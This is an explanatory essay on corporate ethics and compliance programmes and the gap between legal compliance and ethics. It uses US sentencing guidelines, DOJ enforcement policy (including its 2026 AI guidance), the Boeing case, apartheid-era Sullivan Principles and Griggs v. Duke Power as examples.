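# "Ethics and compliance" in corporate programmes, and why ethics is not the same as regulatory conformity

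## What an "ethics and compliance" programme contains

An ethics and compliance programme is the set of rules, training courses, reporting lines, checks and penalties a company uses to try to keep its people from breaking the law or otherwise behaving badly. A single office usually runs it, under a chief ethics and compliance officer. Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs* defines such programmes as policies that promote "law abiding and ethical conduct", but notes that in practice companies pay much more attention to compliance than to ethics.

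The label "ethics and compliance" is common among very large companies. For *Feeling the pressure* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 725 chief ethics and compliance officers at a sample of the largest companies by revenue in six industries and eight countries. The full job title appears in the survey's title, but KPMG mostly shortens it to "chief compliance officer" in the text. The shorter version fits the officers' answers about their top challenges for the next two years, where 33% chose new regulatory requirements, more than chose anything else. None of the eighteen challenges listed contains the word "ethics", and 21% chose the nearest, "enhancing compliance culture".

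Groenewald and Dondé (2017) observed in *Ethics & Compliance Handbook* that many organisations in the United States and Europe combine the ethics and compliance functions, while South African companies tend to keep them apart, mainly under the influence of a national code of corporate governance. Arrangements also differ within countries. In *How to build an ethical, compliance-friendly culture* (2025), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, the governance consultant Annabel Gillard describes companies where the risk and compliance team is responsible for compliance and the personnel department for culture.

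Nobody has a full count of these programmes, but the best recent figures on what they contain come from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers. At the time of the fraud, 88% of the organisations had a code of conduct and 73% had a hotline. Both were much less common in small organisations. Among those with fewer than 100 employees, 57% had a code and 24% had a hotline, compared with 95% and 85% of larger ones. These figures may not hold for companies in general, because every organisation in the sample had suffered a fraud.

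### The parts

Every employee receives the code of conduct and usually has to sign it. It covers subjects such as bribery, conflicts of interest, harassment and confidential information in general terms. More detailed policies provide the forms and set specific limits, such as how large a gift an employee may accept, who may sign a contract and which expenses need a second signature. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), which guides prosecutors in deciding how to treat a company under investigation, tells them to check that the code commits the company to full compliance with federal law and is accessible to all employees.

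Training is meant to teach employees the company's code, and it also gives the company a record that it tried. Most employees take it as an online module with a short test at the end. The Department of Justice wants to know not only who finished but also whether the company teaches high-risk staff differently, what it does with people who fail, and whether it has checked for any effect on behaviour. Gillard argues that making people sign a 40-page code may protect the company legally but does not change what they do.

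A hotline lets employees, and often suppliers and customers, report misconduct or ask for advice. Most hotlines now also have a web form. The European Union's whistleblower directive obliges many organisations to set up internal reporting systems, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. NAVEX, which sells hotline and compliance software, surveyed nearly 1,200 risk and compliance leaders for its *2026 State of Risk & Compliance Report* (2026), and only 53% said that their organisation had anonymous channels.

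Third-party checks cover outsiders who act for the company, such as agents, consultants and distributors. They get special attention because a company that wants to bribe a foreign official usually pays an intermediary, such as a consultant, who passes the money on. The compliance office therefore asks why the business needs the agent, what the contract requires the agent to do, whether the agent is doing it, and whether the fee is normal for that work in that place. It may repeat these checks every year or so.

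The company uses audits and data checks to look for problems that nobody has reported. When a problem surfaces, the compliance office investigates, and the company disciplines the people responsible, with anything from a warning to dismissal. US prosecutors still expect this. According to *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the 2026 policy leaves the older standards on programmes and employee discipline unchanged.

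The chief ethics and compliance officer heads the programme. The officer is supposed to be able to reach the board without going through managers they may have to investigate, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) lists direct access to the board among a programme's requirements. Board involvement varies. In NAVEX's survey, 54% of respondents said their board received regular updates on the programme, 34% had a board committee for it, and 7% reported little or no routine involvement.

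Spending on risk and compliance rises with company size. NAVEX found that companies with 100,000 or more employees expected to spend an average of $14.7 million on it in 2026, compared with about $320,000 for companies with 100 to 249 employees.

### One report, from hotline to closure

A clerk in the accounts office of a haulage company with 10,000 employees might notice that the manager who buys its tyres spent a weekend at a supplier's hunting lodge, and that the supplier's invoices have gone up since. Her suspicion would be reasonable, because ACFE counts unusual closeness to a vendor among the behavioural warning signs of fraud. The median loss in cases with this sign was $300,000.

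She is more likely to fill in a web form than to telephone. In ACFE's cases, 46% of tips came by web form, 34% by email and 23% by phone. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median was 1.65 reports per 100 employees, which would be about 165 a year at the haulage company. She leaves her name off, as a little over half of reporters do. The system gives her a case number so that she can log in again to answer the investigator's questions, though most anonymous reporters never do.

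Someone in the compliance office reads the report, files it under a category (probably conflict of interest) and picks an investigator, who must not answer to the purchasing manager. Prosecutors ask who chooses the investigator, how the company keeps the inquiry independent, and whether it documents the work. The investigator pulls the invoices and the file on the tyre contract, checks whether the weekend was declared in the gift register, and interviews the manager last, so that he has no time to alter or delete his emails.

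Investigators then reach a finding. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, they substantiated 44% of reports, meaning they found the allegation at least partly true. The company may then do nothing, send the manager on a course, discipline him or dismiss him. Training and discipline made up a growing share of outcomes in 2025, while dismissals and other departures became rarer in several categories, including misuse of company assets. The office records the outcome and closes the case. The median case took 28 days, a week longer than the year before.

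The clerk may never learn the outcome of her report. In NAVEX's survey of compliance leaders, 30% said that a lack of follow-up with people who report was a problem in their own organisation, and 51% thought that employees fear for their careers if they speak up. If her boss guesses that she wrote the report and moves her to the night shift, she can file a second one for retaliation, but it is unlikely to succeed. Investigators upheld 16% of such reports in 2025. Many of the claims could have been weak, or many of the investigators timid, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which.

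### The words

People in these offices use several terms almost interchangeably, but the differences between them matter for everything else. The same haulage company can provide an example of each.

| Term | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules that legislatures and courts make and the state enforces | A statute makes it an offence to drive after drinking more than a set amount |
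| Regulation | A detailed rule that a public authority issues under powers the law gives it | A transport ministry caps the hours a lorry driver may spend at the wheel |
| Internal policy | A rule that a company makes for its own people | The company forbids its drivers to make phone calls on the road, even hands-free |
| Compliance | Doing what laws, regulations and binding internal rules require, and being able to show it | A driver takes the required breaks, and the recorder in the cab proves it |
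| Regulatory conformity | The state of meeting the requirements that a law or regulator has set for a company, product or system | A lorry's brakes and exhaust meet the official standard on inspection day |
| Legal risk | The likelihood and cost of being investigated, sued or punished | An overloaded lorry on a road where nobody ever weighs lorries runs little risk of a fine |
| Ethics | Reasons about what is right or wrong, good or harmful, whether or not any rule requires it | The dispatcher may lawfully give the newest driver every Christmas night run, but is that fair? |

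The overloaded lorry breaks the law on every trip, but its legal risk is close to nil. A manager who asks the lawyers "what is our exposure?" and hears "very little" has learned that the lorry is unlikely to be caught, but still doesn't know whether the load is lawful or safe for the cars behind.

Compliance also reaches further than law, since it includes the company's own rules. *Ethics and Compliance*, a short piece by McGough, a law student at Loyola University Chicago, defines compliance as following statutes, rules or policies, and ethics as the moral values by which a person chooses between right and wrong. McGough calls compliance much the simpler idea, which is fair, because one can look up a rule. Gillard illustrates the difficulty of ethics with a company that wants both to be fair to its customers and to respect their privacy. To prove that it treats everyone fairly, the company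 may need personal data that privacy gives it a reason not to collect.

### Three questions under one label

When an employee brings a problem to an ethics and compliance office, the office faces three questions: is the conduct lawful, does it follow company policy, and is it right? Often all three have the same answer, and there is no need to separate them. For example, a tyre buyer who takes a weekend at a lodge as payment for accepting higher prices breaks the policy, wrongs his employer and, in many countries, commits a crime.

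A smaller gift can be lawful and within company policy, but it can still be wrong to let it influence a decision. Suppose a company lets employees give or accept gifts worth up to €50. The buyer must choose between two tyre makers whose bids are close, and that week one of them sends him a €40 bottle of wine. The gift is within the limit, and in most countries a modest present between private firms, with nothing asked in return, is legal. But if the wine changes his choice, the better bid loses and the drivers get worse tyres.

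Suppose the buyer has moved to another department and no longer chooses suppliers. An old friend at the tyre firm retires and gives him a watch worth €200. Keeping it is lawful but breaks the policy, and few people would think the worse of him for it. Or suppose a branch office sends a €40 hamper to the government inspector who examines its lorries, in a country that bars officials from taking any gift. The policy allows the hamper because whoever drafted the limit was thinking of suppliers, but the gift is still illegal.

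Different people can answer each question. A lawyer can say whether the hamper is lawful, and anyone with the policy can check the watch against the limit. Judging the wine requires someone willing to ask how the gift affected the buyer's judgement and who would bear the result, and an office that works from rules may have nobody assigned to do that. If the clerk had reported the bottle, an investigator applying the gift policy would have closed the case in good faith as unsubstantiated, and the board would have seen it as another unfounded allegation.

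A director or regulator judging a programme should start with what its designers meant it to satisfy, since that determines which of the three questions they can answer from its forms and figures. The next step is to distinguish what is lawful from what is right, and to decide whether a company that obeys the law has done enough. After that come the rules themselves and whom they protect, then the evidence on whether different kinds of programme change what people do. Artificial intelligence is best left until last, because companies in that field offer ethics statements where there might otherwise be a law, and answer questions about ethics with proof of conformity.

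## What the programme was built to satisfy

Codes, training courses and hotlines look much the same across large companies, largely because the U.S. Sentencing Commission once listed them in the guidelines that federal judges consult when they sentence people and companies. On 1 November 1991 the Commission added a chapter on organisations. A convicted company would pay a smaller fine if it already had an effective programme "to prevent and detect violations of law". To qualify, the company had to take seven kinds of steps: write down its standards, put senior people in charge of them, keep anyone with a known leaning towards crime out of positions of trust, train its staff, monitor them and let them report crimes without fear, punish offenders, and act on any offence it found.

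### A discount for trying

When Congress set up the U.S. Sentencing Commission in 1984, a Senate report complained that white-collar offenders often got fines small enough to write off as a cost of doing business. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), a history by Commission staff, covers the drafts and hearings that followed. The first draft, in 1986, proposed basing a company's fine either on how blameworthy it was and what it could afford, or on how much harm it had done and how likely it was to be caught. The idea of a lower fine for companies with a compliance programme first came up at hearings in the late 1980s, where agency officials, academics and others testified that companies' own controls deter crime.

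The most a company could expect from its programme was a lighter sentence. Under US federal law, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in their work, including crimes it has forbidden. A jury can therefore convict a company with an excellent programme, and the programme then matters only at sentencing. Under the Commission's rules, a programme could still count as effective even if it had failed to prevent or detect the offence, provided the company had designed it sensibly and enforced it.

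Companies responded quickly to the guidelines. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report of the Ad Hoc Advisory Group on the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2003), the Ethics Officer Association started in 1992 with 12 members and had nearly 1,000 by 2003. In the association's 2000 survey of its members, 85% of the companies that answered had created the post of ethics officer after 1992. The association's members are hardly typical companies, but the timing suggests that the guidelines influenced them. The advisory group knew of no evidence, though, that all these new programmes worked.

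Other agencies borrowed the list. The Department of Health and Human Services built model programmes for health care businesses around seven very similar elements, and the State Department did much the same for arms exporters. The Environmental Protection Agency waived or substantially cut the penalties for most of the 1,700 companies that reported their own violations between 1998 and 2002. In 2001 Congress required financial institutions to have programmes against money laundering, each with a compliance officer, training and an independent audit. Companies that already had an office for one of these duties had good reason to give it the others.

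### What directors have to know

The guidelines also changed what courts expected of boards. In 1995 Caremark International, a US health care company, pleaded guilty to mail fraud. It had paid doctors to refer patients and then billed the government falsely, and the affair cost it $250 million. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, arguing that they had failed to supervise the employees responsible.

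In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about the boards of American companies, approved a settlement in a shareholder lawsuit. The judge thought it very unlikely that the shareholders could have proved a breach of duty, but he also discussed what boards owe their companies. He wrote that anyone trying in good faith to govern a company would have to take account of the heavier penalties and the possible reductions in the sentencing guidelines. He didn't need to say this to approve the settlement, but later courts followed him.

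Until then, directors could rely on *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers*, a 1963 Delaware ruling that they had no duty to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect. After *Caremark*, a board needs some system that gives it timely information about whether the company is obeying the law. But a federal court in New York held in 1999 that shareholders must show a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, so a director who sets up a reasonable system and pays attention to it is fairly safe even if the system misses something.

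The *Caremark* duty concerns information about lawbreaking. If the board of the haulage company learns that its dispatchers give the newest drivers all the unpopular night runs, checks that this is lawful, and takes no further action, it has met its duty on that subject. A shareholder who thinks the practice unfair has no claim.

### A "code of ethics" that includes the rules

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the collapse of Enron and other accounting scandals. Section 406 concerns codes of ethics for senior financial officers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, wrote the rules that implement it. Under these rules, a listed company must publish a code covering its chief executive and its top finance and accounting officers, or explain publicly why it has none. Companies are therefore free not to adopt a code, but few would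 want to publish the explanation.

The SEC defined a code of ethics as written standards reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and to promote honest and ethical conduct, including the handling of conflicts of interest; full, accurate and timely disclosure to investors; compliance with laws, rules and regulations; prompt internal reporting of violations; and accountability for following the code. So a finance director who breaks a regulation also breaks the code of ethics, even if the regulation is technical and the breach harms nobody.

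The Advisory Group saw this as a step beyond legal compliance, because the SEC had made obeying the law one part of ethics and listed it only third. The order of a list is weak evidence for that. A company could satisfy most of the SEC's definition by copying out its legal obligations, since accurate disclosure was already a legal duty, and internal reporting and accountability are ways of enforcing whatever the code contains. Only "honest and ethical conduct" clearly goes beyond the law, and the definition doesn't explain "ethical" except by mentioning conflicts of interest.

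The rules on exceptions are stricter. If a company lets one of these officers depart materially from the code, it must publish a description of the waiver, the officer's name and the date. A company that learns of a material departure and does nothing within a reasonable time has granted an "implicit waiver", which it must also disclose. In August 2002, before the SEC had finished its rules, the New York Stock Exchange proposed a wider code, covering directors and all employees, for all its listed companies. Compliance with the law was one of the code's seven required subjects, along with others such as fair dealing and the protection of company assets.

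### How ethics got into the guidelines

Around the same time, the Sentencing Commission, under Judge Diana Murphy, who became chair after seven new commissioners were appointed in 1999, was considering whether an effective compliance programme already implied ethics or whether the text should mention it. In February 2002 the Commission appointed the Advisory Group to review the criteria. Five months later, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress ordered the Commission to make sure that its guidelines could deter and punish corporate crime.

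Witnesses told the Group that programmes work better in companies where employees want to obey the law, an idea the Group traced to a 1994 article by Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School. The Group also had an Ethics Officer Association survey suggesting that companies were already moving that way. In 2000, 86% of the companies that answered it called their programmes a mixture of compliance and values, and 6% called theirs purely compliance. These were the companies' own descriptions, and a company that has recently appointed an ethics officer is unlikely to call its programme pure compliance.

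The Advisory Group recommended requiring companies to promote a culture "that encourages a commitment to compliance with the law", and deliberately avoided imposing "anything more than the law requires". Companies were free to encourage ethical behaviour beyond that, but the group did not want prosecutors to have to argue, or judges to have to decide, whether a company had good values, because nobody could assess such things objectively and consistently.

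The Group's objection has considerable merit. A judge who reduced one company's fine because its values seemed better would be punishing two companies differently for the same crime, on grounds that neither could have known in advance. But judges routinely decide whether people acted reasonably or in good faith, and the Group was also asking them to assess a company's culture, which is hard to measure too. The objection is stronger against judging ethics in general than against asking, for example, whether managers hid a danger from the people it threatened.

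In April 2004 the Commission voted unanimously to go further than its advisers and require companies to promote a culture that "encourages ethical conduct and a commitment to compliance with the law". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Programs in Chapter Eight*, which sets out the amendment, explains the new phrase in one sentence, as reflecting the emphasis on ethics and values in recent reforms such as Sarbanes-Oxley. The Commission also renamed the programme a compliance and ethics programme, a name much of the field now uses. The new wording took effect that November.

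| | 1991 guidelines | Advisory Group's proposal, 2003 | 2004 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Program to prevent and detect violations of law | The same | Compliance and ethics program |
| Culture the company must promote | Not mentioned | Commitment to compliance with the law | Ethical conduct, and commitment to compliance with the law |
| Misconduct the steps must address | Criminal conduct | Any violation of law, criminal or not | Criminal conduct |

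The Advisory Group left out ethics but wanted programmes to cover every kind of legal violation, including breaches of civil law and regulations (see the last row of the table). The Commission added ethics to the name but kept the required steps on crime. Under the 2004 text, a company must set standards to prevent criminal conduct, audit for it, let employees report or ask about it, respond to it, and regularly assess the risk of it. The board must know how the programme works and oversee it, and everyone from directors down must be trained in it.

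The text does go beyond legal compliance in a few places. A company must try to keep out of positions of authority anyone who has broken the law or behaved in other ways "inconsistent with an effective compliance and ethics program", and it should consider ethics when it hires and promotes. The seven steps are also a minimum, so a judge could in principle find that a company had taken them all and still failed to encourage ethical conduct, but the Commission did not explain how a judge would tell. In its introduction to the chapter, the Commission treats ethics as a benefit that follows from preventing crime. Grilli and colleagues describe the opposite of an ethical culture as one whose leaders take part in crime or seem indifferent to it.

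### Working out a fine

The calculation in the Commission's current *Guidelines Manual* shows what a programme is worth in money. Suppose the haulage company also carries freight for a US government agency, and clerks at one depot overcharge the agency by $20 million to earn their bonuses. The company is convicted of fraud. The judge first works out the base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence. The gain and the loss are both $20 million. Assume the table figure is no higher, so the base fine is also $20 million.

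The judge then calculates a culpability score, which measures how far the company itself was to blame. Every company starts with five points. The judge adds points if senior people took part in the crime or tolerated it, if the company has a record of similar offences, if it broke a court order, or if it obstructed justice. The judge subtracts three points if the company had an effective compliance and ethics programme. Cooperating with the investigation and accepting responsibility takes off another two, or five if the company also reported the crime to the authorities promptly, before an investigation was imminent.

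Each score has a lowest and a highest multiplier. For a score of 5 they are 1 and 2, so the fine range is $20 million to $40 million. The three-point credit for the company's programme lowers its score to 2, where the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8 and the range is $8 million to $16 million. The judge normally chooses a fine within the range, but the guidelines have been advisory since 2005, so judges may depart from them.

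| What the judge finds | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to raise or lower the score | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $20–40 million |
| An effective programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $8–16 million |
| No effective programme, but cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | 3 | 0.6 to 1.2 | $12–24 million |
| An effective programme, with cooperation and acceptance | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $1–4 million |
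| No effective programme, but the company promptly reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $1–4 million |
| A top executive took part, in a company of 5,000 or more people | 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $40–80 million |

Self-reporting brings more credit than the programme does. In this example, a company that reports itself reaches the lowest range without any programme credit, so the credit would add nothing. The programme may still be useful, because a company can't report a crime it hasn't found. A company gets no programme credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence. It usually gets none if its top people took part, unless it meets conditions the Commission added in 2010, including that the head of compliance reports directly to the board and that the company found the crime before outsiders did.

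No step in this calculation measures ethics. The loss to the victims comes closest, and it helps to set the base fine, but a judge considers only losses from a crime. If the depot had charged the agency a ruinous price that the contract allowed, there would be no conviction and no score. The ethical part of the test for an effective programme has no points of its own either. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*, a table of every factor that judges applied in fiscal 2025, has separate lines for factors such as prior offences, broken orders and obstruction, but only one yes-or-no line for the whole compliance and ethics programme.

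### Eleven credits in thirty years

Hardly any company has received the discount. Grilli and colleagues counted 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal 1992 and 2021. Of these, 398 had some kind of compliance and ethics programme, and 11 received the discount for an effective one. The paper gives the 398 as 10.4%, but they are about 8% of 4,946, so the percentage evidently excludes cases where the records didn't show whether the organisation had a programme.

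Of the eleven, six had fewer than 50 employees and ten were privately owned. Seven had points added because leaders took part in the crime or tolerated it, and none had reported itself. The court records don't describe the programmes in enough detail to show what made these eleven effective.

This doesn't show that programmes don't work or that the credit is a sham. Courts applied the fine formula to only 2,421 of the organisations, because it excludes environmental crimes and several other kinds of offence, and a judge can skip it when a company has no money. Of the convicted organisations, 70% employed fewer than 50 people, and ACFE's figures suggest that small organisations often lack even a code of conduct. Most importantly, the count leaves out every company that avoided conviction, including any whose cases prosecutors dropped because they had good programmes.

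Grilli and colleagues suggest that lacking a programme may contribute to a company's prosecution. That is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with similar companies that were not prosecuted. Programmes have also become more common among convicted companies. In fiscal 2021, 58% of sentenced organisations reported having one, and it was the only year in the period when more than half did.

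The newest figures are similar to earlier ones. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*, courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal 2025, and judges used the fine formula for 36 of them. One of the 36 received credit for an effective programme. Twenty-four had points added because people in authority took part in the offence or deliberately ignored it, and none had reported itself. Environmental crimes, which the formula doesn't cover, made up 37% of all cases. Judges also ordered 16% of the organisations to develop a compliance and ethics programme, usually as a condition of probation.

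### What prosecutors ask

A large company benefits more from avoiding conviction altogether. In 1999 the Justice Department told prosecutors to weigh the adequacy of a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and versions of that instruction have remained in place since. Grilli and colleagues quote the three broad questions that prosecutors now ask under the guidance: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company is applying it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice.

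According to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors assess the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges. A company with a poor programme can therefore still improve its position by building a better one after the authorities have caught it. This is a sensible way to prevent the next crime, but it also means that an outsider may learn more from a good new programme about the company's last investigation than about its principles.

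The rules have kept changing. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice issued a single policy on corporate enforcement and self-reporting for nearly all its criminal cases against companies. The May 2025 version had applied only to its Criminal Division, according to Paul, Weiss. MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations* reported that a new Fraud Division has been told to follow the department's general policies on companies. Prosecutors weighing charges for corporate fraud "must place great weight" on factors such as whether a case involves government programmes, national security or immigration offences, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*. Such a list can sharply change a company's legal risk within a week without making the fraud any more or less dishonest.

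The department added questions about artificial intelligence in September 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024), prosecutors were to consider what technology a company used, whether it had assessed the risks and taken steps to reduce them, and how far people were involved. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced fuller guidance for judging programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the Trump administration calls "Super Intelligence". Stephen Weiss, one of the officials who presented it, urged companies to limit what AI agents are authorised to do, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

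Much of the nine-page memo concerns evidence. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed, decided and warned about, and what the AI system itself did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*). The department added that it was not creating new legal obligations or prescribing a particular way of keeping records. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, reported that the department promised not to act as a "general regulator" of AI, and that it expects companies to have rigorous controls and to find and fix problems quickly.

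These questions are sensible, and a company that can answer them will also find it easier to learn whom its AI has harmed. But they are about proof. If the haulage company let an AI system assign the night runs, its logs might show exactly who set the system up, which warnings they received and why the newest driver got every Christmas shift. Even if that record fully satisfied a prosecutor, the driver could still reasonably complain about the shifts.

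The memo may even discourage an ethical choice. Robinson notes that it mentions "zero data retention", under which the provider of an AI model doesn't store what users type or what the model answers. A company might choose this to protect its customers' privacy, and might now have to justify it to a prosecutor who finds the records missing.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, about flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. In January 2021 Boeing accepted a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge and drop it later if the company keeps its promises. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5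 billion, most of it compensation to airlines and $500 million of it to the victims' families. It also promised to maintain a programme to prevent and detect fraud, and to report on it to the department for three years.

In January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department was due to expire, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. That May, the department told the court in Texas that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a compliance and ethics programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Boeing replied that it had honoured the agreement.

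Boeing's promise and the finding that it had breached it both concerned fraud. Prosecutors did not have to decide whether Boeing was treating passengers and its own engineers as it should, or whether a safer company would have spent its money differently. The legal and ethical questions were closely related in this case, since misleading a regulator about an aircraft is wrong for much the same reasons that it is a crime. But a company can make unsafe aircraft without defrauding anybody, and a programme designed to detect fraud would then find little.

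The finding did not lead to a conviction. Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but in December the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal. In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the case in return for $1.1 billion in payments and spending, including $455 million for Boeing to spend on its compliance, safety and quality programmes. That November the judge dismissed the charge at the government's request but made clear that he disagreed, according to *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (Wicho, 2025), a post on a Spanish technology blog. Boeing thus avoided trial partly by promising to spend more on its compliance programme, after prosecutors had accused it of breaking an earlier promise to run an effective one.

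In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let Boeing shareholders go ahead with a claim that the board had failed to oversee safety before the two crashes, and the directors settled. In 2026 the court dismissed a later suit over the safety and manufacturing problems that led to the Alaska Airlines blowout, as Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reported.

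## Two separate questions: is it lawful, and is it right

Whether an act is lawful depends on rules that somebody with authority made for a particular place and time, while whether it is right depends on what it does to people and on things like deceit, broken promises and unfair treatment. The two answers are often the same, since legislators usually forbid things for moral reasons.

One way to keep the two questions apart is to write down a reason for each answer. The legal reason has to be a rule. For example, running an overloaded lorry is unlawful because a statute limits its weight. The ethical reason has to be about people and what happens to them. Running the lorry is wrong because it takes longer to stop, and the family in the car ahead never agreed to the extra danger. "It is right because our policy allows it" gives only a rule, so it doesn't answer the ethical question.

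One way to separate the two questions is to imagine that the legislature has repealed the rule and see which reasons for following it remain. If no law prohibited commercial bribery, the tyre buyer who awarded a contract in exchange for a weekend at a lodge would still have cheated his employer. For other rules, nearly all of the moral reason to comply comes from the rule itself. Driving on the right was no better than driving on the left until a rule or custom settled it, but now anyone who ignores the choice endangers everyone else. The chance of getting caught is a matter of legal risk and should not enter into whether an act is lawful or whether it is right.

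### The four combinations

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Merck gives away a drug for river blindness | American companies in South Africa keep their canteens segregated, as apartheid law required |
| Unlawful | American companies in South Africa desegregate those canteens | Duke Power demands diplomas and test scores that have little to do with the job, and so keeps Black workers out |

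In 1987 the American drug company Merck announced that it would give ivermectin free, for as long as necessary, to anyone who needed it against river blindness, a parasitic disease found mostly in Africa. The patients could not have paid for it. Merck could lawfully have left the drug unsold, and a compliance audit would have found nothing wrong. Most conduct that is both lawful and right is more routine, such as paying a small supplier on time.

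Under apartheid, the system of racial segregation that South Africa enforced from 1948 to 1994, American companies could act wrongly by obeying the law. The historian Webb describes how they came to rely on apartheid laws for their profits. Factory law required managers to keep separate canteens for Black and white workers.

In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Black American minister who sat on the board of General Motors, published a code for American companies operating in South Africa. According to Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles*, the first item was to end segregation in all eating, comfort and work facilities, and another was equal pay for equal or comparable work. Companies that followed the code had to break South African law. By the mid-1980s plants were desegregating despite the law, and some Black supervisors had white subordinates.

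The South African authorities seldom prosecuted companies for following Sullivan's code, so breaking the law carried little legal risk. The companies' motives were also mixed, because campaigners used the code to decide which companies' shares investors should sell. Desegregating a canteen did not settle whether a company should have been in the country at all. In 1987 Sullivan himself decided that his code had failed to end apartheid and called on American companies to leave.

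Companies are tempted to decide too easily that breaking a law is right. Uber began operating in several cities without the licences that local officials said it needed, and argued that passengers were better off. Perhaps some were, but Uber also stood to gain a great deal. It is a good sign if breaking the law costs the company money and the company does it openly. The firms that signed up to the *Sullivan Principles* gained no competitive advantage from a shared canteen, and they had to report on their progress every six months.

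Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs. The US Supreme Court ruled against it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts that neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and that both disproportionately kept out Black workers. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices held that good intentions were no defence. The policy was also wrong, because it denied people better jobs for reasons unrelated to those jobs, at a company that had openly confined Black employees to its worst-paid department until 1965.

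### How the two standards differ

People make the law, and courts can settle what it means. If the haulage company and its regulator disagree about a weight limit, a court decides, and its decision binds even those who think it is wrong. No court can settle whether something is right or wrong in the same way. If the directors vote that the Christmas rota is fair, the vote settles what the company will do, but it doesn't make the rota any fairer.

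In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, distinguished law from morality. He wrote that anyone who wants to know only the law must look at it as "a bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him. For Holmes, the law consisted of predictions of what the courts will do, which is what the bad man wants to know. It hardly matters to the bad man whether a payment is a fine or a tax, and some companies come to treat a penalty as a price by taking the same view.

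Holmes meant this as a way of studying law, and he denied that it was cynical. He called the law the "external deposit of our moral life", but he also insisted that states can and do enforce wrong statutes. In *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, Luban (1997) argues that Holmes overstated his conclusions because he had a taste for radical rhetoric.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the bad man is a strange basis for a theory. Many people are puzzled rather than bad, and would do what the law requires if somebody told them what it was. Most employees who ring a compliance office for advice are probably like this, so an adviser who tells them the odds of being caught hasn't answered their question.

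Laws also differ between countries. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 makes it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business, but it exempts payments that speed up routine work, such as stamping a customs form. The UK's Bribery Act 2010 has no such exception. A purely American company can therefore make such a payment of $20 to a customs clerk without breaking the US statute, while a British company that does the same commits an offence at home. In either case, an importer who can't or won't pay waits longer. Moral judgements can also vary from place to place, for example about how large a polite gift can be, but that is because gifts mean different things to people in different places.

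The law on hiring tests changed twice after *Griggs*, but an irrelevant test did the same harm to a good applicant throughout. *Griggs* required an employer to justify a test that shut out one group more than others. In 1989, in a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court instead required the workers to prove that the employer had no good business reason. Congress moved that burden back to the employer in 1991.

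The South African code's legal status changed in a similar way. When members of Congress proposed to make its main elements compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million, the Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* accepted their substance but objected to legal compulsion. In 1986 Congress required American employers of 25 or more people in South Africa to desegregate their workplaces. The reasons for desegregating a canteen were as good in 1976 as in 1986. Moral opinion also changes, but people who give up an old opinion usually conclude that the practice had always been wrong, whereas nobody concludes from the repeal of a speed limit that exceeding it had always been legal.

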